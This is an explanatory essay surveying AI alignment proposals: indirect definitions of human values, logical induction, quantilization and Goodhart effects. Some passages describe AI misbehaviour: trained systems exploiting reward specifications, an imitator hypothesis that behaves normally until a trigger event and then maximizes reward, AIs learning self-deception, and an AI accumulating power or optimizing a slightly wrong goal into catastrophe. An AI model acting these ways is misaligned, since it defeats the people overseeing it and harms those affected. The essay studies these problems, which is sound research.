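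Christiano had made a similar point to Kosoy, using people as the example. A person can try to maximize the output of a reflective process that is much too long to simulate, "to the best of their abilities", and Christiano thought this was good enough. Kosoy doubted that people can do it. Kosoy argued that their sense of which mathematical statements are likely comes from experience with short proofs and refutations, and that a predictor trained this way would do very poorly on statements that have neither a short proof nor a short refutation. Christiano agreed that an optimal predictor of the process almost certainly does not exist, but replied that the AI needs to be close to optimal only at shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources. Such an AI could be far better at acquiring resources than at judging what the deliberators would want done with them. Christiano later raised a related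 concern about the 2012 definition, that an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal.

The pointer argument answers the objection about computability, but it does not help with replacement by training because it assumes the AI already has the definition as its goal. Another commenter on Morphism's post said that research on QACI is about which goal would be safe, and leaves open how to get an AI to pursue it. Christiano conceded to Kosoy that a symbolic definition of what people want is not suitable for training.

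### Mistakes made with the right goal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about the philosophical side of AI alignment, replied to Morphism with a question about Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Wei Dai thought it possible that neither man had a pointer to the right values, but also possible that both did and made mistakes they would have avoided if they had been smarter or had thought for longer. If the second explanation is correct, a correct pointer is not enough to prevent disasters. An AI would have to act before it fully understood its goal, with enough confidence in its guesses to be useful, and Wei Dai asked what would keep it from making a catastrophic mistake in the meantime.

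Morphism thought overconfidence was largely a human problem. In this view, humans became overconfident through an arms race between lying and detecting lies, which the liars mostly won by believing their own lies. An AI with no reason to deceive itself should therefore be more rational for its level of intelligence. Morphism gave this a probability of about 60% and would not have staked the fate of the universe on it. Wei Dai answered that developers already use training to punish AIs for saying things people dislike, and will probably punish them for their thoughts too. An AI might then learn to deceive itself for much the same reason people did. In the malaria example, an AI with the right goal would cause the extinction if it believed M1 even a little too firmly.

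Gradual deployment might reveal this kind of overconfidence while the stakes are low. A commenter on Leake's dialogue argued that QACI makes this difficult because the plan requires so much of the AI that it probably would not work until the AI was strongly superintelligent. The commenter preferred a system whose capabilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary.

Wei Dai and Morphism also disagreed about averaging itself. Morphism saw handling moral uncertainty as just part of maximizing expected value. Wei Dai objected that some moral theories do not fit that framework, and that nobody has settled how to weigh the ones that do against each other. Morphism considered theories outside the framework almost certainly wrong, and proposed bounding utilities to solve the weighing problem.

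Bounds can make things worse, depending on how designers impose them. Suppose they rescale each verdict separately, so that its worst action gets 0 and its best gets 1. A then scores 1 and B scores 0 under M1, and the scores are reversed under M2. The expected values become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the AI releases the mosquitoes. The rescaled scores no longer reflect that an error under M2 is far worse than an error under M1. Christiano's construction partly avoids this problem, because all of the AI's hypotheses concern one number on a scale that the deliberators choose. QACI is more exposed to it, because its definition mixes scores between 0 and 1 from different possible worlds, and the users in those worlds may not use the scale in the same way.

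### Beliefs about facts that nobody has computed

An expected-value maximizer's choices depend on its probabilities, and ordinary probability theory cannot supply them for logical facts. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The deliberators' verdict is also a logical fact, so the reasoner would already know it.

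*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for reasoners that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. It treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

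This condition forces the reasoner to learn patterns. If it kept pricing shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger *n*, a trader could keep selling it shares at that price and pay out on only about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. To stop the losses, the reasoner must lower the price to about 10 cents, assuming it has no efficient way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also learns in good time that a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. In the limit, its beliefs are logically consistent.

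"The deliberation values action A at more than 5" is a statement about the output of a computation, so a logical inductor would give it a probability. The inductor could also learn patterns from deliberations short enough to run. Logical induction therefore supports Christiano's assumption that a reasoner can have principled beliefs about an output it has not computed.

Logical induction offers much less to an AI that has to act now. Its criterion rules out unlimited profits for traders but allows any finite number of mistakes. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the whole sequence would still meet the criterion. The AI on the island has to choose on one particular day, and no theorem guarantees that 0.6 is a sensible price for M1 on that day. Traders profit from bad prices as proofs settle which shares pay out, but no proof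 of the full verdict will arrive in time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it wastes computing resources, its good properties hold only in the limit or after a poorly bounded time, and it neither makes decisions nor chooses what to think about.

### Hypotheses that favor somebody else

In the exchange with Leake about the order of operations, the reader, apparently the AI safety researcher Cleo Nardo, raised a different objection. Suppose the AI gives a total probability of 5% to hypotheses on which the process returns a malign answer, for example because a hostile AI has planted a file that looks like the user's. Whether these hypotheses deserve so much weight depends on the AI's prior. If the AI averages over all its hypotheses, the malign ones influence what it does. Nardo suggested drawing one hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities,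 and maximizing only its utility function, which would give a benign result with 95% probability. Nardo would make the draw once, when the AI starts work, and keep the result. With a fresh draw at each step, the chance of avoiding every malign hypothesis for 50 steps would be less than 8%.

How much a 5% weight on malign hypotheses can influence the choice depends on the range of the scores. If the scores have no limits, a malign hypothesis can assign −10,000 to every action except the one it favors, which will outweigh any ordinary consideration. M2 can prevent the extinction in the malaria example in the same way, since averaging treats a threat like a sincere warning. With scores between 0 and 1, as in QACI, the malign hypotheses can at most give 1 to the action they favor and 0 to its rival. That action then wins only if the other hypotheses, on average, rate it less than about 0.053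 below the rival. Whether a loss of that size matters depends on how the deliberators have used the scale.

Drawing one hypothesis has its own drawbacks. On the island, the AI would have a 60% chance of drawing M1 and releasing the mosquitoes, and a 24% chance of doing so when M2 was true. By the AI's own probabilities, the procedure is worth 0.6 × (−34) + 0.4 × 7.6 = −17.36, compared with 7.6 for averaging. After the draw, the AI behaves like a best-guess maximizer whose guess was chosen at random, and has no more reason to check the guess or keep its options open. Nardo's method therefore protects against adversarial hypotheses that would manipulate the average, but gives up protection against ordinary uncertainty. Nardo was unsure whether it was safer overall.

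Leake's dialogue distinguishes accidental errors from deliberate fakes. If the definition sometimes picks out a meaningless file by accident, the resulting scores should be noise, and Leake hopes that the real answers will outweigh them in the average. Leake does not expect averaging to work against deliberate fakes. One alternative is a bargaining rule called Rose, which would combine the scoring functions in a way that reduces what can be gained by threats. Leake and Persson's formalization leaves open whether to use Rose or a simple average. Another idea in the dialogue is to treat extreme ratings as less probable, but this would also weaken a sincere warning like M2.

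### Approximating the expectation

An AI cannot compute the expected value exactly either. Edge's *Humans*, a talk about human and machine rationality, points out that the classical standard tells agents to maximize expected utility however hard the calculation is, which no real organism or computer can do. When there are a huge number of possible verdicts, the AI has to decide which ones to consider and for how long. An AI that maximizes expected value therefore has to approximate its average over the verdicts, and this approximation can be wrong, just as a single model of the deliberation can.

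Suppose the AI saves time by ignoring every hypothesis with a probability below 5%, and that M2 has a probability of 3%. The full calculation gives 6.7 for A and 7.97 for B, so the AI should spray. Without M2, the values are 10 and 8, so it releases the mosquitoes. Random sampling is not much safer, because if the AI draws 20 hypotheses according to their probabilities and averages over them, there is a 54% chance that M2 is not among them. The AI starts with enough doubt to avoid the mistake, but either shortcut can remove that doubt.

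The AI could estimate whether a longer calculation would be worth the time, but that estimate takes time too. At some point it has to stop and rely on a rule it has not checked. Christiano raises this difficulty at the end of the essay on Arbital. He says real systems may have to think about how to think, and will probably not work by calculating an expected value for every action. He considers this difficulty the best reason for people to study decision theory now, though he thinks they might be able to leave the subject to an AI.

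An AI that uses an unchecked rule has not necessarily replaced the deliberation with its own model of it. If the AI can review its shortcuts, it may find that ignoring unlikely hypotheses leads to choices that score badly by its own fuller estimates of U, and start including those hypotheses. But if its designers have fixed the 5% rule permanently, M2 will not affect any decision while its probability is below 5%, however terrible the extinction would be.

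## The view that the AI should rely less on its model

Averaging over hypotheses protects an AI only if its probabilities are sensible. Some researchers therefore accept that the AI's model of the deliberation will be wrong in places, and look for ways to make its errors less harmful. Designers can give the AI a goal it can predict better than a distant deliberation. They can also keep it from searching too hard for the action its model rates highest, since an action may rank first only because the model overrates it.

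### A chain of future selves

Christiano looked for a new target mainly because he worried that an AI able to acquire power might be unable to reason about the 2012 definition. A lesser worry was that the simulated people might reach bad conclusions because they would live in conditions very unlike anyone's real life. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a different definition. The sketch assumes a solution to the report's main problem, which is how to get an AI to answer honestly about things that it knows and people cannot see.

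The new goal is still a judgment people reach after long reflection, but these people live in the real world and the AI protects them while they think. Nobody today can say whether some alien form of life would matter morally, because the answer may require concepts nobody has yet. But a person can say which of several possible versions of themselves, a day from now, they would rather trust with the decision. Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock the person's door tonight. It predicts what the person will be like tomorrow in each case and answers questions about both. If one future self has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the person will probably choose the one who has eaten.

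The chosen self then picks a successor in the same way, from all the possible worlds the AI is considering. Since that self does not exist yet, the AI has to predict the choice. The process continues for a long time, and then the AI takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. A person can also choose another human, or even a machine, as their successor, for example if they are about to die or know someone wiser. Later members of the chain may have had generations to learn and build tools, so they can judge consequences that the first person could not.

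### What the AI would have to predict

Christiano and colleagues think an AI needs to understand that distant people will want to be safe and to have influence over their world, and that they will be unhappy if they lose that influence, but they do not expect it to predict these people's opinions in any detail. The AI can then protect people, gather resources for them, and wait for them to decide how to use the resources.

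An AI that wanted power for itself would need much the same reasoning, because it would have to gather resources for future copies of itself, which would do the same for later copies. If such an AI can plan that far ahead, an equally capable AI working for people should be able to as well. Its only extra work would be to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change. If no AI can plan that far ahead, no rival will take the far future away from people, and the AI working for them can focus on nearer concerns.

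In the river example, this goal makes the AI's opinion of dams much less important. The AI can repair pipes and dig wells now, and leave the decision about the valley to later people. A wrong guess about their decision does no harm if the AI never acts on it. The people can also test the first link of the chain, though not the later ones, by comparing what the AI predicted they would say tomorrow with what they do say.

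The plan depends on people being able to wait. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complex plans, and that people must accept a future in which AI systems do only the basics until humans have worked out what they want. If the town's wells will run dry next summer, leaving the valley alone is also a decision, and the AI still has to guess what people would decide. The plan also has the AI accumulate power. An AI that had replaced the people's wishes with its own model might gather the same resources in the same way, and people would discover the difference only when they tried to use them.

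### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai questioned Christiano about the new definition and doubted that the predictions it requires would be so easy. Each person in the chain picks a favorite from many possible worlds, so the chain may lead to someone in a world that the AI considers very improbable. If each chosen world had a 50% chance of following from the last, the world reached after 20 choices would have a probability of about one in a million. An AI that seeks power needs to predict likely futures well, but it doesn't need to predict a person in such an unlikely one. That world might also have strange features that make its inhabitants hard to understand.

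Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will exist in the world the AI brings about, and ideally indistinguishable from them. Christiano also feared very alien delegates, partly because they might behave strangely. This restriction keeps the predictions manageable but limits whom a person can choose as a delegate. They could no longer choose the wisest successor they can imagine if nobody like that is going to exist.

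Wei Dai also asked how the AI would get the last person in the chain to give an opinion about today's decision, since that person would almost certainly be thinking about their own life and problems. The AI could copy that person into a virtual environment, explain the situation and ask for advice. But the copy would then know it was not living in the real world, and Christiano had wanted a definition that put nobody in that position.

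In Christiano's answer, each person only expresses wishes about their own future, much as they would give instructions to their own AI, so nobody has to judge a distant world. The AI predicts these wishes and checks whether it could carry them out. If it finds that it would have too few resources by then, it counts this against its current plan and considers a different course of action today that would leave it better prepared. The future people do not need to know about any of this.

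Christiano did not think the strong form of this would work. People may grow wiser and realize that part of their past was bad. If they say so, the AI may choose a different past, and then they will never exist. This gives them a reason to claim to be satisfied. And if people prefer any future they recognize as their own, the AI would have no incentive to gather resources for them. Christiano had no clear answer to this, but thought that many other ways of defining values face the problem in a worse form, and that some avoid it only by being vague about what "values" means.

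### Whether a nearer target is shortsighted

The chain can run for many generations, so the last person in it may not share today's outlook. But each person chooses a successor by the standards they already have. Christiano and colleagues compare the process to a bucket brigade, in which water spilled at any point is lost to everyone further along. If each of 1,000 daily handovers had an independent 0.1% chance of going permanently wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. They consider this kind of risk essentially inevitable, because people also shape their future selves through everyday choices without AI. The comparison is fair, but the reason for idealizing the deliberation was to do better than ordinary life.

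Manipulation is a particular danger because a person may not notice it at any step. In one of the report's examples, someone watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The proposed defense is for the AI to consider many possible future selves who watched different advertisements and whom the person today would trust equally. Nearly all of them think that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, so the AI can give little weight to the one who disagrees without understanding how the advertisement worked.

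The same defense could suppress moral discoveries. Suppose a slaveholder in 379 compares a thousand possible future selves, and only one hears Gregory of Nyssa's condemnation of slavery and accepts it. The other 999 think this one has gone wrong, as the viewers of the other advertisements do about paperclips. An AI that discounts unusual conclusions would also discount the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

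Christiano and colleagues recognize a related problem. If people could reason well in only one kind of air and slowly went mad in every other, most possible atmospheres would drive them mad. They respond by giving extra weight to conditions like the ones in which humans evolved. This works for air, but it would not help Gregory, because the familiar world was the one without the sermon. A good argument might still turn up in more and more possible futures until most of them contained people who accepted it. An AI that waited for this would reach the right answer, but people would remain enslaved in the meantime.

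### The case for a limit on optimization

Designers can limit how strongly the AI selects for whatever target they choose. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some limit is necessary in principle. In their account, the objective that developers train a system on differs from what the developers want, and the trained system differs from that objective because the data are finite, the model has limited capacity and training stops short of the best solution. These gaps may do little harm while the system selects weakly for high scores. Under strong selection, errors can account for more and more of the score, until further optimization makes the results worse.

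Whether and when this happens depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this in advance, because nobody can express the true goal formally. Their conclusion still applies to Christiano's U, which has a formal definition, because nobody can compute U.

Proponents of this view suggest stopping the optimization early, to leave a safety margin, or restricting the capacity of the model. But developers can't tell how early to stop if they can't locate the breaking point. If they stopped after a month, they might have stopped too late, or they might have given up useful performance unnecessarily. Restricting the capacity of the whole system would also make its model of the deliberation less accurate, so limiting the search for actions seems better than limiting the model.

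A mathematical analysis, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), indicates how tight a limit might have to be when extreme errors are fairly common. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the figure is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. An AI's designers cannot calculate the correlation between the surrogate and U, so they would need a limit that does not depend on knowing it.

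### Drawing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit in 2015 and called it quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The AI ranks the actions by its surrogate, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that fraction. With *q* = 1, it imitates D. As *q* approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer restricted to the actions in D.

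Let the hidden cost *c*(*a*) be the amount by which the surrogate overrates an action, or zero if it does not overrate it. Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the probability Q(*a*) that the quantilizer takes an action is at most D(*a*)/*q*. It follows that

E_Q[*c*] = Σ Q(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ D(*a*) · *c*(*a*) = E_D[*c*] / *q*.

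The expected hidden cost is therefore at most the average hidden cost of the trusted distribution divided by *q*. If the average is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the bound is 0.1. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, states that choosing from the top 10% has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of relying on the distribution itself, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

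Suppose the town by the river trusts its engineers. Of the projects they would propose, 90% are pipe repairs, 9.8% are canals and 0.2% are dams. As before, the surrogate scores these at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the deliberators score them at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Only the dams have a drawback that the surrogate misses, and it overrates them by 0.5, so its average overestimate is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of a dam | Average surrogate score | Average deliberators' score |
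|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.702 | 0.692 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In each row, the two averages differ by exactly 0.001 divided by *q*, so the worst case the bound allows can occur. The best of these settings is *q* = 0.1, but the town cannot see the last column. It sees the surrogate's score, which keeps rising as *q* falls. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make this criticism in *Embedded Agency*, arguing that each reduction in *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

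The bound holds whatever the AI's goal is, as long as the AI draws its actions this way. An AI with *q* = 0.01 would choose a dam at most 20% of the time even if the surrogate had long ago replaced the deliberation as its goal. Quantilization therefore limits the damage from replacement but does not prevent it.

Rewarding the AI for choosing actions that are likely under D would not give the same protection. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that an AI maximizing a weighted sum of an action's score and its likelihood tends to settle on a single action, which may be badly overrated. Taylor proved that quantilization achieves the highest expected score on the surrogate of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under D.

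### Where the trusted distribution would come from

In a small enough world, an agent could trust every option equally. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that explores every state and then settles in a randomly chosen one with a high observed reward. If one state in 100 has a false reward and the threshold for "high" is suitable, the agent's long-run average shortfall in true reward is at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the real world, random actions would mostly be useless, so human behavior is the obvious source of options.

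A strong argument for basing the distribution on human behavior is that people have acted on the world for a long time without destroying it, so catastrophes must be rare among their ordinary actions. This is less reassuring about U, because the deliberators may condemn things that people do every day. A distribution based on fourth-century landowners would have included a great deal of slavery. If the average hidden cost of their actions was 0.3, the bound for *q* = 0.01 would be 30, which gives no protection when scores run from 0 to 1.

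The guarantee works only for requirements that people meet in practice, even if they forget to state them. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explicitly assumes that teachers demonstrate whatever they leave out of the stated goal. The landowners neither stated nor demonstrated what they required. Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the errors. It holds if actions can be much worse than their scores but not much better. If they can be much better but only slightly worse, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If the errors have no limit in either direction and designers know only their average, only imitation has a guarantee, because a few hugely underrated actions could offset many overrated ones in the average, and the quantilizer might discard the underrated ones.

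An AI would probably have to learn the trusted distribution from examples, which creates another weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a standard way of training language models, in which developers penalize a system for straying far from a "base policy" that imitates people. The paper shows that if the base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator, the penalty may hardly constrain the system in new situations.

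Suppose something happens for the first time, such as the river freezing in June. The imitator has records of what engineers did before such an event but not after it. One hypothesis is that they will carry on as usual. Another is that they will carry on as usual until the river freezes in June and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the records perfectly. If the second takes Δ more bits to write as a program, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, however long the records are. A system that maximizes reward can amplify this small probability while incurring only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model under such a penalty and found that it exploited simple behaviors that its base model had not ruled out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

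A quantilizer that used a learned distribution could fail in a similar way. If that distribution gave a 0.2% probability to something no engineer would do, a *q* of 0.01 would let the AI do it 20% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. People can answer that question, unlike questions about the deliberators' verdict. But the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that penalties have a further problem, because staying close to the base policy does not fix a reward that has too many extreme errors.

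### Whether a weaker optimizer would be useful

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from the real objective. A car had to leave a valley quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right, a hopping robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which did not count as proper play. The systems that fully optimized the reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the real objective. The quantilizers always did better than these systems, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee.

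Quantilization is most useful when people sometimes do very well at a task but usually do not, and much less useful when they almost never succeed. If the engineers would come up with a brilliant plan once in 100,000 proposals, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 1,000 attempts. If only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, an AI would need a *q* of about one in a billion to solve it reliably. Keeping the AI's hidden cost below 0.1 would then require the average hidden cost of human attempts to be below one in ten billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that. A quantilizer competing with unrestricted maximizers would be at a disadvantage on these problems.

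Long tasks add to the difficulty, because a quantilizer that makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The AI could instead rank entire plans and draw once, which would make any sequence at most 1/*q* times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in a simplified setting. Its algorithm shows that the calculation in that setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

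The limit might also disappear when the AI builds a successor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that also quantilize. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. That depends on whose behavior the distribution describes, since building a powerful maximizer would be less bizarre for engineers today, who routinely write optimization software, than for people in the Middle Ages.

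### Motives that do not have to be exactly right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether safe AI needs a goal like U. In an essay on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he grants that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values could produce a nearly worthless world. This would be a decisive problem for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people could trust to optimize the future without accepting correction. But Carlsmith thinks AI systems can be safe without long-term motives that people would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. They need to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, even if their other motives are strange.

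This kind of safety depends on how an AI judges its actions. An agent that refuses to lie will not tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week, because it is not trying to minimize its lies. Similarly, an AI could reject any action that does not follow its instructions, even when obeying now would lead to it being shut down. Such an AI can tolerate more error than a sovereign one because it has to behave safely only in the situations it actually meets, and people can restrict the dangerous options available to it. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though some specially designed pictures would fool it.

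An AI like this can still be useful for distant goals, since people can instruct it to pursue them. Carlsmith accepts that some AIs will have to do this, and that pursuing those goals strongly will put pressure on the rules meant to restrain the AIs. An AI that will not lie, for example, may find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to reject such options, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He focuses mainly on earlier, weaker systems, because they could help people make the next ones safe.

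For the river town, this would mean using an AI that does not have the deliberators' verdict as its goal. The town could still ask it to estimate the verdict, and the estimate would contain the same errors as before. But the residents of the valley could dispute the estimate, and the town could refuse to build the dam even if the AI was sure that the deliberators would approve. The decision would reflect what the town's people think now, including any views they have not yet learned to question.

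## Whether strong optimization picks out the model's errors

The case for limiting an AI's search rests on the claim that the action that scores highest under its model of the deliberation is likely to be overrated. Whether this is true depends on what kind of errors the model makes and whether the AI allows for them.

### How selection inflates an estimate

Suppose the river AI compares 100 plans for sharing out the water, and the deliberators would score every one of them at 0. The AI's estimates contain random errors that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for a plan picked in advance would be right on average. But the AI picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average for 100 plans and about 4.9 for a million. The highest estimate rises, though the plan is no better, because comparing more plans gives the AI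 more chances to make a large error in some plan's favor.

Plans usually differ in value. The last two columns of the table cover the case where the true scores also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors.

| Plans compared | Highest estimate if every plan is worth 0 | Highest estimate if true scores vary | True score of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
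| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

When true scores vary, the AI does better by comparing more plans, but the winning plan's true score is on average only half its estimate. A plan can rank first because it is good or because it is overrated, and in this example both contribute equally to the winner's estimate.

In a regressional Goodhart effect, each option's score is its true value plus noise, so the option with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score. This would affect an AI that estimated each plan's score by running one short simulation of the deliberators' debate. Some plans would score well only because their best advocate happened to speak first, and the plan with the highest score would probably have had some luck of this sort.

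### What a Bayesian discount repairs

An AI that knows how noisy its estimates are can correct for this. Let *m* be the average true score and *e* the error, which is zero on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a plan with the estimate *x* has an expected true score of

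*m* + (*x* − *m*) · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(*e*)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the second example both variances are 1, so the AI should halve its estimates. It then expects 3.4 from the best of a million plans and gets 3.4 on average. In the first example the true scores do not vary at all, so the AI should discount every estimate to 0 and conclude that it has nothing to choose between.

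If all the estimates are equally noisy, the discount changes the plans' expected scores but not which plan ranks highest, so the AI makes the same choice. The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the AI estimates a canal at 3 with an error variance of 1, and a dam at 4 with an error variance of 4. With true scores distributed as before, the canal's expected score is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the dam's is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so the AI should build the canal.

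Bayesian reasoning can greatly improve on choosing the option with the highest measurement. Demski and Garrabrant describe a measure that always misses the true value by exactly 10, upward or downward with equal probability, when the true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1. An option measured at 11 is almost certainly worth 1, since a true value of 21 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an option measured at −8 is almost certainly worth 2. A Bayesian would therefore choose the second option, although it measures 19 points lower.

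The general principle does not depend on bell curves. Suppose the AI scores each action by its expected value given all the evidence, Û(*a*) = E[U(*a*) | evidence], and then uses any rule at all to choose an action *J* on the basis of that evidence. Then

E[U(*J*)] = E[Û(*J*)].

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this identity in a proof. The identity holds because Û already includes everything the evidence implies about each action, so learning which action scored highest adds no information. An AI that scores actions this way does not, on average, overestimate the action it picks, however many it compares. Searching a larger set also cannot lower the expected true value of its choice.

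Demski and Garrabrant note that such estimates often take too much computation and can be trusted only if the prior, the probabilities the AI starts with, reflects the world well enough. The average in the identity uses the AI's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, the identity only describes what the AI expects to happen.

### When errors are harmless and when they take over

Suppose an AI makes no correction and picks the option with the highest estimate. A constant error still does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

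When errors vary, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, they become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are uncommon but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves results for both cases when the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of options the model scores above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have much lighter ones, that expected value falls back to that of an option chosen at random.

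Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1, while true scores are still standard normal. Among ten plans, the largest error is typically about 4, so the true scores still have some effect on which plan ranks first. Among a million plans, about one has an error above 1,000, and no plan is likely to have a true score much above 5. The winner is then the plan with the largest error, and its true score is 0 on average, the same as that of a plan chosen at random.

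A correct discount is especially useful here. By the AI's own statistics, the expected true score is about 1 for a plan with an estimate of 4 and almost 0 for a plan with an estimate of 1,000. An AI that knows this will choose a plan with an estimate near 4 and gain about 1 on average, while an AI that trusts the top estimate will gain almost nothing on average.

The evidence on tails in real systems is mildly reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two openly available reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score a language model's responses. One scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the other scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. Both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for text with an extreme score also found only modest scores. But light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed and don't prove it. The favorable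 theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true values, which they probably are not.

Designers could rule out heavy tails by limiting scores to a fixed range, such as QACI's range from 0 to 1. This prevents one enormous error from outweighing everything else, but a terrible action could still get a score of 1.

### Selection beyond familiar cases

From ordinary projects, an AI might learn a model in which the deliberators approve of whatever leaves the residents content. The model works well as long as projects make people content by giving them clean water and dry houses. But if the AI searches widely enough for the plan that the model scores highest, it may find one that adds a sedative to the water supply, which would horrify the deliberators.

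This is an extremal Goodhart effect, which occurs when strong selection leads to actions very different from those for which the measure and the true value were correlated. The AI would get the same score if it ran its model again, so the error does not come from a noisy estimate. A weaker search would not reveal the error, because none of the first 100 plans involves a sedative. Demski and Garrabrant say that as optimization gets stronger, the regressional Goodhart effect tends to appear first and the extremal effect later, so someone who has dealt with the first may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

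*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how strict a test must be to exclude such failures. In the paper's model, researchers first check that an AI's value function agrees closely enough with the human one. The AI then optimizes the world for its own function with increasing power. The AI's function is catastrophic if this optimization always drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level.

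Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings, as two trains approach. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and value the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. Its value function passes any test that allows disagreement about one setting in four, but a strong optimizer using it will cause the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, only a test that requires complete agreement excludes every value function that would lead to catastrophe. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an AI that is wrong about only one of them could still cause a catastrophe. The requirement is somewhat looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic value function must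 then be wrong about all of those as well.

They find that no test of this type is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic function in a world that varies continuously. Such a function can meet any tolerance the researchers choose for the size of disagreements and any limit on how often larger ones occur. It can match human values almost everywhere and add a spike at the worst state, thin enough that a random sample will almost certainly miss it.

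An AI can cause disaster even when its beliefs about what matters are true. In another example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. It may end up serving as many terrible meals as possible.

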